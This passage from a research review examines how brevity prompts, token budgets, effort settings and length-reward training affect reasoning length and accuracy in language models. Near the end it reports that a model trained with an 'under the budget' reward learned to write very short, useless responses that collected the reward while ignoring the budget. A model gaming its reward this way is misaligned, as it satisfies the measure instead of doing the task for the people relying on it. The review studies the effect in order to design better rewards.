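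| Output lengths | Needs 50 | Needs 120 | Needs 400 | Average length | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 150 | 300 | 900 | 450 | 3 of 3 |
| Every output cut by half | 75 | 150 | 450 | 225 | 3 of 3 |
| Every output cut by two thirds | 50 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 1 of 3 |
| 150 tokens for every question | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 2 of 3 |
| Exactly the minimum | 50 | 120 | 400 | 190 | 3 of 3 |

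Cutting the outputs by half doesn't reduce accuracy, but cutting them by two thirds makes the model get two of the three questions wrong. Two of the rows average 150 tokens but differ in accuracy because the tokens are divided differently among the questions. Solving all three takes at least 190 tokens on average, and to achieve that the model would have to know in advance the minimum number of tokens each question needs.

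Lee and colleagues tested 31 prompts on five models and three sets of mathematics problems. The prompts ranged from "Only give the final answer" to "Think step-by-step", and some asked for bullet points, Chinese or bad grammar. With 29 of the 31 prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one MATH-500 question correctly if its response was longer than about 53 tokens and incorrectly otherwise.

For each question, they chose the length threshold that best separated right outputs from wrong ones. These thresholds correctly classified 90% to 97% of outcomes and predicted each prompt's accuracy to within about 6% on average. Some of this fit would appear even if length had no effect. If a model answers a question correctly with 28 of the 31 prompts, a threshold below its shortest output classifies 90% of the outcomes correctly. The researchers also estimated the thresholds from the same outputs they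 classified.

Models write far more tokens than the estimated minimums. GPT-4o averaged 266 tokens on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt and 190 with "Be concise", while the estimated minimum averaged 24. On MATH-500, the figures were 635, 505 and 172. TALE, which uses estimated budgets, did not get closer to the minimums than simpler prompts. On one set of problems, its output lengths had a correlation of 0.51 with the estimated minimums, compared with 0.54 for a prompt that asked only for improper grammar.

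All five were ordinary models that wrote a few hundred tokens at most, so the hypothesis may describe reasoning models less well. Some evidence points to a minimum for them too. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on small computational tasks that can be made larger. On the harder kinds of task, accuracy fell quickly towards random guessing when reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 solved nearly everything, and the number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the size of the problem. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest item, the models were nearly perfect without reasoning.

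The rule that longer output never lowers accuracy is less plausible for reasoning models. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, where a model keeps writing after reaching the right answer without changing it, from harmful overthinking, where the extra text leads it to a wrong final answer. A strict threshold is consistent with verbose overthinking but not with harmful overthinking.

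### Accuracy under enforced limits

Because models rarely stay within tight budgets, prompts alone cannot show what would happen if they did. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, enforced the limits with software. They tested 30 open models, six of them reasoning models, on GSM8K and MATH-500. When a model came within 25 tokens of the limit, the software inserted "Time's Up!" and the opening words of a final answer, which the model then completed. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that this might happen but did not say when.

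They also compared ways of arranging the solution. A step-by-step prompt leaves the answer until the end, while an answer-first prompt asks for a quick answer and then a check. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Step by step, 150 tokens | Answer first, 150 tokens | Step by step, at least 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (ordinary) | 48.1% | 78.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (ordinary) | 39.0% | 82.8% | 94.8% |
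| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 56.3% | 88.8% | 95.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 72.3% | 76.7% | 94.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 45.7% | 60.9% | 95.5% |

Every model lost accuracy under a 150-token limit, but prompting for the answer first recovered much of the loss for the ordinary models. This prompt raised accuracy by more than 32 points for Qwen2.5-32B and by about four for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Sun and colleagues explain that the distilled models follow the requested format only after writing a reasoning trace, and the limit may stop them before then.

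Under a token limit, a model that writes shorter solutions can also outperform a more capable one. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-7B beat the 14B model at every limit from 100 to 400 tokens, although the larger model is more accurate when it can finish. The 7B model's solutions were about 14% shorter on average, so it was further along when it reached the limit.

Accuracy fell more on MATH-500. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 86.0% with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 46.0% with a limit of 200. The non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B was the most accurate of the 32B models at limits up to about 1,000 tokens, and the reasoning models did better only at higher limits. Most brevity prompts shorten reasoning much less than these limits do, so the results suggest how much accuracy a model might lose if it fully complied with a very small budget.

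### What the extra tokens contain

Lee and colleagues concluded that the length of reasoning matters far more than its form. Wang and Reid (2026) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, which compares short and long traces that follow the same plan.

One study sampled each of 25 models many times on the same questions, without asking for brevity, and picked pairs of traces in which the longer one had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. A language model read both traces with the numbers hidden and judged whether they took the same approach. This step matters because a model tends to write more when an attempt is going badly, so longer traces can be less accurate even if their length doesn't cause the errors. In Qwen3-4B's unmatched samples, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, which almost disappeared when the traces took the same approach.

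On MATH-500, the longer traces of 13 independently trained reasoning models were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the shorter ones. The distilled DeepSeek models were an exception, with longer traces 1.9 points more accurate. Much of the evidence on brevity prompts comes from these distilled models, including the small but consistent accuracy losses that Hong and colleagues measured with Chain of Draft. Other reasoning models may therefore lose slightly less accuracy from mild shortening.

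Wang and Reid then had a language model label the extra material in each longer trace, without showing it which answers were correct. Restating and elaborating were no more common in pairs where the longer trace won than in pairs where it lost. Checking was more common where the longer trace won, both for the distilled models and for the other reasoning models. In a separate test on six models, they padded concise traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed near that of the concise traces and below that of a real explanation of similar length.

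The two sets of results are compatible because the comparisons remove different things. Lee and colleagues' shortest outputs contained no reasoning, so length and content fell together. In Wang and Reid's pairs, even the shorter trace contained the whole plan. Removing words does little harm to accuracy while the plan remains intact, but accuracy suffers when steps start to go missing. Wang and Reid's pairs cannot show whether a brevity prompt removes only words or also steps, since a model that tries to be brief may choose a different plan.

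### Stopping two runs at the same point

When a brevity prompt shortens reasoning without changing accuracy, the model may have reasoned more efficiently and reached the answer sooner, or it may have reasoned as usual and skipped the end. Comparing finished runs does not reveal which happened.

Suppose a model normally finds the right answer after 600 tokens, checks it and stops at 1,100. With a brevity prompt, it stops at 900. If it still finds the answer after 600 tokens, the prompt has only removed some checking. If it now finds the answer after 400, the reasoning has improved. Both cases produce a correct answer and an 18% shorter trace. Stopping the model at 500 tokens would distinguish them, because it would have the answer by then only if its reasoning had improved.

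Carlon and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond and 500 MMLU-Pro questions. They ran each question with and without a length instruction, cut both traces after the same number of tokens and ended the reasoning there. They then took the answer letter the model gave the highest probability. If a run had finished before the cut, they used its own answer.

They checked the method in several ways. When they applied it to completed traces, it reproduced the model's own answer at least 98% of the time. Replacing the start of a trace with reasoning about a different question lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 17.8 points, so the forced answers depended on the reasoning. Accuracy also rose with trace length. With no length instruction, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on MMLU-Pro without reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, compared with 76.8% for its finished runs.

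The main prompt, which combined a token limit with advice on strategy, shortened typical traces by 12–17%, but changing the limit barely changed their length. On MMLU-Pro, the median trace was between 881 and 929 tokens at every limit, compared with 1,094 without the prompt.

These are the accuracies when both runs stopped at the limit stated in the prompt:

| Stopping point | GPQA Diamond, no instruction | GPQA Diamond, with prompt | MMLU-Pro, no instruction | MMLU-Pro, with prompt |
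|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 42.3% | 41.8% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| 2,048 | 52.5% | 53.2% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| 8,192 | 59.6% | 60.3% | 75.9% | 75.1% |
| 16,384 | 60.6% | 62.0% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

The differences in accuracy are small, with some gains and some losses. Only the two-point gain on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens is distinguishable from zero, and it shrank to 0.4 points when Carlon and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same questions with eight runs each. The gain was 2.5 points on a second set of 500 questions, so a slight early benefit on this test remains possible.

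At 16,384 tokens nearly every run had finished, so the last row is close to an ordinary comparison of final accuracy. The prompt did not measurably lower accuracy there, but it shortened the traces by only about an eighth.

### "Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly"

The eight-run experiment compared several instructions on the 500 MMLU-Pro questions. One instruction included no number and asked for "a very concise reasoning strategy" and a usable answer quickly.

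| Instruction | Median tokens | Finished by 512 | Accuracy at 512 | Accuracy at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 | 20.3% | 59.7% | 72.1% |
| Irrelevant "control number" of 512 | 1,020 | 21.2% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Limit of 512, number only | 924 | 24.1% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| Limit of 512, with advice on strategy | 900 | 25.0% | 60.1% | 72.0% |
| Limited budget with advice, no number | 874 | 25.0% | 60.1% | 71.8% |
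| Notice of a stop at exactly 512 | 857 | 25.4% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| Concise, early answer | 679 | 36.4% | 63.5% | 73.1% |

The concise instruction shortened the median trace by 37%, about twice as much as any instruction with a number. Telling the model it had a limited budget worked as well as telling it the budget was 512 tokens. Matching the number to the actual stopping point did not help either. With the main prompt, accuracy changed by −0.2 points (uncertainty range −1.0 to +0.6) when the number matched the stopping point, compared with when it did not.

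At 512 tokens, the concise instruction raised accuracy by 3.8 points (95% interval 2.1 to 5.6). Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of runs that had finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Accuracy rose much less than this share because many of the ordinary runs would also have answered correctly if forced to answer at that point.

Even among pairs in which neither run had finished reasoning, the concise runs were 2.7 points more accurate. Carlon and colleagues removed the instruction to be concise before reading out the answers, so it could affect accuracy only through the text already written. The instruction therefore seems to make useful reasoning appear earlier, as well as cutting text from the end. None of the numeric prompts clearly had this effect.

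The advantage at 2,048 tokens was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.4 to +2.4. It was 2.2 points when the model could write out its answer after the cut, and 2.7 points on the second set of questions. A small benefit at that length is plausible but uncertain. A less tightly controlled comparison on the harder GPQA Diamond questions found only small and mixed differences at 512 tokens.

Neither stopping point measures final accuracy. At 2,048 tokens, 18% of the concise runs and 28% of the ordinary runs were unfinished, probably on harder questions than average. The extra reasoning in the ordinary runs could still have improved their accuracy later.

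### Low and high effort in gpt-oss

Carlon and colleagues applied the same idea to the trained effort settings of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let a low- or medium-effort run finish, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length. If the lower-effort run took 400 tokens, for example, they compared its answer with the one the high-effort run would give after 400 tokens.

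The lower-effort runs were ahead by 14.5 to 26.3 points in all eight combinations of model, test and effort. The comparison comes when the lower-effort model finishes reasoning and the high-effort model is usually still partway through, so the lead does not mean that low effort produces better reasoning token for token.

To see how much this explained, Carlon and colleagues stopped every run at 512 tokens and divided the accuracy gap according to which runs had finished. These are the results for low effort compared with high, in percentage points:

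| Model and test | Total gap at 512 | Only low effort finished | Neither finished | Both finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | +10.6 | +11.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | +4.6 | +6.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | +19.0 | +15.8 | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | +7.7 | +7.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

Most of the accuracy gap came from questions on which only the low-effort run had finished reasoning. Where both runs were still reasoning, the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The same was true for medium effort.

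High effort could still be more accurate when it was allowed to finish. Accuracy was also lower at low effort than at medium effort on Omni-MATH-2, a set of difficult open-ended mathematics problems. Among runs that finished, gpt-oss-20b solved 47.8% at low effort and 61.5% at medium effort, while gpt-oss-120b solved 61.2% and 70.6%. These figures come from a single run per question, but the differences are large.

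Finishing early also made the models confidently wrong more often. In 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the high-effort runs cut at the same length. A model's probabilities may therefore be less useful for flagging doubtful answers, even when accuracy improves.

Adding a numeric budget to the effort setting had no consistent effect on accuracy at 512 tokens. Carlon and colleagues caution against using their results to rank prompts against effort settings, because they tested the two on different models.

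### When accuracy holds and when it falls

The safest tokens to cut are those that a model writes after it could already have answered. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the reasoning comes after that point in four reasoning models. They divided traces that ended in a correct answer into steps, then found the fewest opening steps the same model needed to get the answer right when forced to answer early. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after that point. For most combinations of model and test, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the traces.

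That range overstates what a prompt could safely remove. Zhai and colleagues found the stopping point using the known correct answer, which a model normally doesn't have. Their method would also count a lucky guess after the first step as sufficient reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same openings, the removable share fell to 31–60%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) defines the stopping point as the point where a model's trial answer first matches its final answer, and reports that 41–52% of tokens come after it. All these estimates are well above the 12–17% that the numeric prompt removed from Qwen3-14B's traces, which may be why accuracy held there.

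Less of a model's reasoning can be cut on harder problems. In MATH-500, 73% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's steps were removable on the easiest problems, compared with 46% on the hardest. The share also depends heavily on the model, since 85% of QwQ-32B's steps were removable even on the hardest problems.

Length also seems to matter most on questions that a model sometimes gets right. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled three Qwen3 models repeatedly on GSM8K and MATH-500 and grouped the questions by how often each model solved them. On questions solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and it fell when traces were longer or shorter than that. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. The grouping accounts for some of this, since a question that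 a model almost always solves leaves little room for accuracy to vary. He, Zhou and colleagues studied natural variation in length, so the result for easy questions may not hold when traces are cut much shorter.

More reasoning does not reliably correct a trace that is heading for a wrong answer. Carlon and colleagues took the openings of Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately from these openings, it was right 20% to 30% of the time, depending on the test and the length of the opening. When it first wrote a long new continuation, it was right 27% to 38% of the time. Cutting such traces short would lose some correct answers, but fewer than one might expect from their length.

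Shorter reasoning can improve accuracy when the model has a tight token limit. If software stops the model at 512 tokens, an instruction to answer early or a lower effort setting can help the model finish a short trace instead of running out of tokens partway through a long one. Without such a limit, the model can finish the long trace, and the advantage of brevity can disappear or reverse.

Shorter reasoning is most likely to reduce accuracy when a model still has to find an approach, as on the long DeepMath problems where Chain of Draft and TALE lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy. Accuracy can also fall when an instruction suppresses useful reasoning as well as unnecessary reasoning. This may be why two brevity prompts lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on code by 17 to 19 points.

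## Why models miss the limits they are given

Researchers have proposed at least six reasons why reasoning models miss stated budgets. A full explanation has to cover both overshooting and undershooting, because a model that writes several times more than a tight budget allows may use only a fraction of a loose one. It also has to be consistent with the modest shortening that most length instructions produce.

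### Training rewards answers, not length

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format, such as putting the reasoning between the thinking markers. Neither reward depended on whether the model kept to a length stated in the prompt. If this is why models miss budgets, the length of the reasoning should depend on the problem and hardly at all on the budget. The model would overshoot tight budgets and undershoot loose ones.

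This explanation also predicts that rewarding the right length would fix the problem. Aggarwal and Welleck provide strong evidence for this in *L1* (2025). They rewarded a reasoning model for both accuracy and meeting the requested length, and its outputs then satisfied the limit in the prompt.

Training a model on examples that stay within a token limit may not be enough to make it obey one. The version of s1 trained with a token limit in each question learned to imitate reasoning traces that fit those limits, but it still exceeded the limits it was given. This may be because imitation doesn't penalize a model for exceeding a limit, though s1's training set of 1,000 questions may also have been too small.

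The lack of a length reward does not explain why models respond to some wordings and not others. On GPQA Diamond, Carlon and colleagues measured these median traces for Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Median tokens |
|---|---|
| Be thorough | 4,847 |
| Irrelevant number | 4,222 |
| Limit of 512 tokens, number only | 3,690 |
| Limited budget, no number | 3,654 |
| Be concise and answer early | 3,080 |

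The model wrote 57% more when asked to be thorough than when asked to be concise, so it could adjust the length of its reasoning on request. But as on MMLU-Pro, stating the number 512 shortened the trace no more than mentioning a limited budget. This may be because earlier training on ordinary instructions taught the model what "concise" means but gave it little practice in relating a token count to its own reasoning.

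### Models may be unable to count their tokens

Muennighoff and colleagues explain s1's failure more simply, saying that current models "cannot count tokens". They add that earlier work suggests OpenAI's o1-mini cannot follow token instructions either. A trace contains no running total, so a model told to stop at 2,000 tokens has to track its position some other way.

Their countdown of steps removed most of that difficulty. Each step showed how many steps were left, and the last was always number 1, which should have prompted the model to finish. Poor counting cannot explain why the model sometimes continued after its own countdown had reached zero.

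Poor counting would also produce a different pattern of errors. If a model's estimate of its own length could be off by half in either direction, it might write 500 to 1,500 tokens when asked for 1,000, and 8,000 to 24,000 when asked for 16,000. Length would still rise roughly sixteenfold with the budget, but in the tests on competition problems it rose by about a quarter at most. Poor counting could explain that only if the model had almost no sense of its own length, and *L1* shows that training can overcome whatever the limitation is.

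Models do seem to track something related. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for a sense of progress in two distilled DeepSeek models. They used the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. For every token in a finished trace, they calculated its relative position:

relative position = number of tokens so far / total tokens in the trace

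A simple weighted sum of the activations predicted this position well on problems that had not been used to fit the weights.

Relative position is of little use for following a token limit. A model halfway through its reasoning has used 400 tokens if the trace is 800 tokens long and 4,000 if it is 8,000 long, so it could be under or over a 1,000-token limit. A model could therefore track how close it is to finishing without tracking how many tokens it has used. Eisenstadt and colleagues looked for relative position, so their result does not rule out a separate token count.

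### The stated number fades once reasoning begins

A model might register the budget when it processes the prompt but lose that information while reasoning. Carlon and colleagues tested this with an activation readout, a small statistical model that predicts a fact from the reasoning model's activations. If its predictions are accurate on new questions, the activations contain that fact in an easily usable form.

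They took Qwen3-14B traces written under one of four budgets, from 512 to 16,384 tokens. They fed the prompt and the opening of each trace back into the model and recorded its activations at five layers. One readout guessed which of the four budgets the prompt had stated. Another guessed whether the prompt contained a length instruction at all. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, averaged so that each possible answer counts equally:

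| Reasoning tokens so far | Which budget? GPQA Diamond | Which budget? MMLU-Pro | Any instruction? GPQA Diamond | Any instruction? MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 25.8% | 26.1% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| 512 | 27.8% | 25.9% | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| 2,048 | 26.2% | 34.3% | 62.3% | 58.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

At the end of the prompt, the readout nearly always identified the budget. After 64 tokens of reasoning, it did no better than guessing. The highest figure after that point, 34.3%, comes from only 69 questions. Throughout the reasoning, there was still a weaker sign that the prompt contained some length instruction.

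The model's traces were somewhat shorter under the length prompt but almost the same length for every budget. This is consistent with the number having no influence after the first few tokens, in which case the model will miss both tight and loose budgets.

Even after the number "fades", it is still in the prompt, and the model can look back at it whenever it produces a token. The readout shows only that a simple classifier could not detect the number in the activations at later positions. The number may have disappeared from them because the model had no use for it, in which case the fading is a symptom of the training and not a separate cause. The step countdown is also evidence against forgetting as a full explanation, because s1 still overran with the remaining allowance in view.

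A trained effort setting is easier to detect in the reasoning than a length prompt. A classifier given only the text of the first 64 tokens identified whether gpt-oss was running at low, medium or high effort with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The signal from Qwen3-14B's length prompt was weaker and had disappeared from the text by 512 tokens.

### The problem sets the length

Another explanation is that a model settles on a rough reasoning length when it reads the problem, and a stated budget does little to change it. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could predict the length of a trace before it began. They recorded activations at the marker that opens the reasoning and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict the number of reasoning tokens. They used distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B,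 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on problems from the MATH dataset.

The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 across a range of models. For one distilled Qwen model it was 0.84, which means the prediction accounted for about 71% of the variation in length (0.84² = 0.71).

A prediction is not necessarily a plan. Harder problems take more steps, so activations that reflect difficulty would predict length even if the model had planned nothing. Sheng and colleagues therefore also tried to change the length directly. They subtracted the average activations for the easiest problems from the averages for each harder level. The four resulting differences pointed in almost the same direction and grew with difficulty. They then added a multiple of the average difference, r, to the model's activations, h, while it worked:

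new h = h + λr

A negative λ shortened the reasoning and a positive λ lengthened it, but the length of the visible answer did not change. A negative λ also made the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, which explains how it shortened the reasoning. Accuracy generally fell as the reasoning got shorter, although on easy questions the models could use far fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

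Eisenstadt and colleagues also shortened reasoning by shifting their progress signal forward. They asked a distilled 32B model how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. Normally, the model kept questioning its own argument and had not finished after 2,048 tokens. With the shift, it reached the correct answer, 720, in 806 tokens. This is a single chosen example, but it shows the model could solve the problem with a much shorter trace.

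These experiments suggest that reasoning length depends on internal signals about difficulty and progress. They do not show whether a budget in the prompt affects those signals, because the main comparisons varied the problem or altered the activations directly. Sheng and colleagues also worked mainly with Qwen-based models, so other model families may behave differently.

Some of the reasoning length is necessary. *Critical Thinking* (2025) used puzzles that require a model to follow a simple machine from one state to the next. The best reasoning length rose with the number of moves, not with the number of states the machine could be in. If a budget is too small for the required moves, the model must either exceed it or guess.

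But much of the reasoning is unnecessary, so what the problem requires cannot fully explain its length. In *DyCon* (2026), a language model read finished traces and marked where the correct answer first appeared. The median was 33% of the way through the trace for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports that models use 5 to 20 times more computation on simple tasks without becoming more accurate, mainly because they check too much and explore too many alternatives.

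The LessWrong post *The termination circuit: how reasoning models stop thinking* describes a possible reason. On most of the school arithmetic problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved, its answer was stable about halfway through the trace. The post attributes the decision to stop to a few layers near the end of the network, which seem to check that the work has been verified. If larger models work similarly, a trace has to be long enough to pass this check as well as to find the answer, and a token limit in the prompt may have little effect on the check.

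### Long reasoning weakens instruction following

Missed budgets could also be part of a more general problem with following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MathIF to study this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It has 420 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level, each with one to three added rules. The rules cover length ("Answer with less than 500 words"), language and keywords, formatting, and how the response must begin or end.

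The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in only 50.7% of cases. In the three models that Fu and colleagues examined by trace length, compliance was lower when traces were longer. As with ReasonIF, difficulty alone could explain this, because the models also followed fewer rules on hard problems.

To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Fu and colleagues lengthened traces on the same problems. Each time R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The share of rules it followed on GSM8K fell steadily as the number of these extensions rose from two to eight. Difficulty cannot explain that decline, but the model was small, and being kept from finishing eight times is unusual.

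They also trained the same model further with reinforcement learning, using different caps on response length. A correct answer earned no reward if the response exceeded the cap.

| Cap in training | Followed every rule | Average share of rules followed | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
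| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

Models generally did better at mathematics under looser caps but complied with them less often. The effect on compliance is small, since the gap between 19.1% and 14.3% is 20 problems out of 420.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a long reasoning trace puts too much text between the instructions and the answer. When they repeated the instructions at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B followed all of them in 59.3% of cases, up from 43.8%, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* also reports that inserting guidance into the reasoning improved instruction following.

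This evidence bears only indirectly on reasoning budgets, because the MathIF rules apply to the response and few of them concern length. A reminder at the end of a trace can improve the answer, but it comes too late to shorten the reasoning. When the rule is a length limit, the link between long traces and poor compliance is also partly automatic, because a long trace breaks the limit.

The timing also counts against the idea that a long trace gradually weakens the instruction. In Carlon and colleagues' test, the budget was already unreadable after 64 tokens, whereas gradual weakening should leave it readable early on and make it disappear later. Long reasoning may make compliance worse, but it is unlikely to be the reason the trace first departs from the stated number.

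Training for reasoning may weaken instruction following regardless of how long a particular trace is. When Fu and colleagues trained the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B on long reasoning traces, the share of cases in which it followed every rule fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning without those traces reduced it to 10.5%, or to 14.5% when the reward also covered the reasoning format. The two versions of *L1* in the benchmark followed every rule in 19.8% of cases, a little more than the 17.1% for the distilled model of the same size. Learning to follow a length limit apparently did not make them much better at following other instructions.

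### Repetition loops

Some traces run far past a limit because the model repeats itself. Once a passage has appeared several times, the most likely continuation may be the same passage again. A request at the start of the prompt can make a loop less likely to begin, as some prompts did in the code-generation tests, but it does not reliably stop a loop that has already begun.

*Stop Spinning Wheels* (2025) divides reasoning into an early stage with too little exploration, a middle stage in which correct answers usually appear, and a final stage that can turn into needless repetition or an endless loop. Loops can also begin when a model is stuck. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), most models had lower success on formal-language tasks when they reasoned longer. The researchers think repetitive loops are the likely reason.

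Methods for breaking loops tend to act from outside the model's reasoning. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that detects repeated passages with a classifier on the model's activations. The method interrupts the trace after two long repetitions in a row or five short ones, adds a phrase such as "Let me reconsider...", and lets the model continue under a fixed token budget.

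A few looping traces can distort the average length. If 95 traces have 4,000 tokens each and five loop until they reach 32,000, the mean is 5,400, or 35% above a normal trace, while the median stays at 4,000. Loops can therefore explain why some traces far exceed a limit, but not why typical traces exceed a low limit or why a model stops well short of a high one.

### Which causes fit errors in both directions

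| Proposed cause | Overshoots tight budgets | Undershoots loose budgets |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for keeping to a length | Yes | Yes |
| Poor token counting | Yes | Yes, but length should still rise with the budget |
| Number fades after the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Problem sets the length | Yes | Yes |
| Long reasoning weakens instruction following | Yes | Weakly, since short traces should suffer least |
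| Repetition loops | Yes, in extreme cases | No |

The causes that fit both directions best are compatible with one another. Training without a length reward could leave a model with no use for the stated number, which would explain why it fades, and the problem would then determine most of the length. A general sense that the prompt wants brevity could still shorten the trace somewhat. In a simple formula:

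expected length = c × usual length for the problem

Here c is the effect of being asked for brevity at all, and the stated budget does not appear. The adherence error is then:

adherence error = (c × usual length / budget) − 1

Qwen3-14B's median on GPQA Diamond fell from about 4,490 tokens to 3,740 with a limit of 512, so c is about 0.83 and the error is +6.3. If c stays the same at a limit of 16,384, the formula predicts an error of −0.77. The measured median of 3,925 tokens gives −0.76.

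The formula fits less well on school arithmetic, where the stated number did have some influence on how much Qwen3-8B wrote.

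## Training a model to obey a limit, or enforcing one

A numerical limit in the prompt can control reasoning length if developers have trained the model to obey it. Software can instead end the reasoning trace at the limit, which needs no training but may cut off useful reasoning.

### Two length rewards on a number game

Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens under every budget. They also tried to train a small model to follow a budget, using Qwen2.5-3B, a base model without any reasoning training. The training task was CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target. For example, with 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a target of 15, one solution is (4 × 3) + 5 − 2.

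DeepSeek-R1's original reward covered only format and correctness. They added a third part:

reward = format + correctness + λ × length reward

Here λ is the weight of the length reward, which they set to 1. They tried two length rewards, where L is the budget stated in the prompt. The first paid 1 if the response had fewer than L tokens and 0 otherwise. The second paid 1 if the response was within 100 tokens of L and 0 otherwise. For a budget of 300, some invented responses would earn:

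| Response length | "Under L" reward | "Within 100 of L" reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 1 | 0 |
| 250 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 350 tokens | 0 | 1 |
| 500 tokens | 0 | 0 |

A 40-token response gets the full "under L" reward at any budget above 40, so a model can get the reward almost every time while ignoring the budget. The model trained this way wrote very short responses that met the budget but were of little use. The other reward gives credit for a 40-token response only when the budget is below 140, so the model has to adjust its length to the budget. The model trained with this second reward was the only one that consistently followed the budget. Stating a budget in the training prompts without rewarding compliance did not work.

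Matching a length while learning the game is hard, so the allowed gap began at 600 tokens and narrowed to 100 over the first 1,000 training steps. The resulting model was the only version that was more accurate when the prompt asked for more thinking. It was still less accurate than the model trained on the original reward, despite training for 1,300 steps instead of 900. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that monitoring length puts an extra load on the model. The reward may also encourage a model to stop before it has a solution, or to keep writing after it has one.

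In one example, the model had about 300 tokens to make 18 from 73, 91 and 36. It found (36 + 73) − 91, verified it, noted that it was still within the budget, and then checked the same sum again. DeepSeek-R1 had almost never mentioned its budget.

### How L1 learns a length

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 with a reward that changes gradually with the size of the error. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, and used 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Each prompt ended with "Think for n tokens", where n was a random number from 100 to 4,000. The reward for the first version, L1-Exact, was:

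reward = c − α × |n − m|

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the requested length, m is the length of the output, and α is the penalty for each token above or below the requested length, set to 0.0003. If the requested length is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer in 1,200 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.0003 × 200 = 0.94, a correct answer in 3,000 tokens gets 0.4, and a wrong answer in exactly 1,000 tokens gets 0. A correct answer therefore gets a higher reward than a wrong one of the right length unless it misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens.

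The second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling. Aggarwal and Welleck made it by training L1-Exact further with a different reward:

reward = c × clip(α × (n − m) + δ, 0, 1)

The clip function limits the result to between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer that is 200 tokens under the ceiling earns 0.56, and one that is 200 tokens over earns 0.44. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. This removes the incentive that undermined the "under L" reward in CountDown, where a short response earned the length reward even if it was wrong.

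### L1's precision and accuracy

On mathematics, L1-Exact's average output length was within about 3% of the requested length, for requests from 512 to 3,600 tokens. This figure overstates the model's precision because outputs that are too long offset those that are too short. If half the outputs have 800 tokens and half have 1,200, the average error against a target of 1,000 is zero. The root mean square error, in which misses don't cancel, was 18%.

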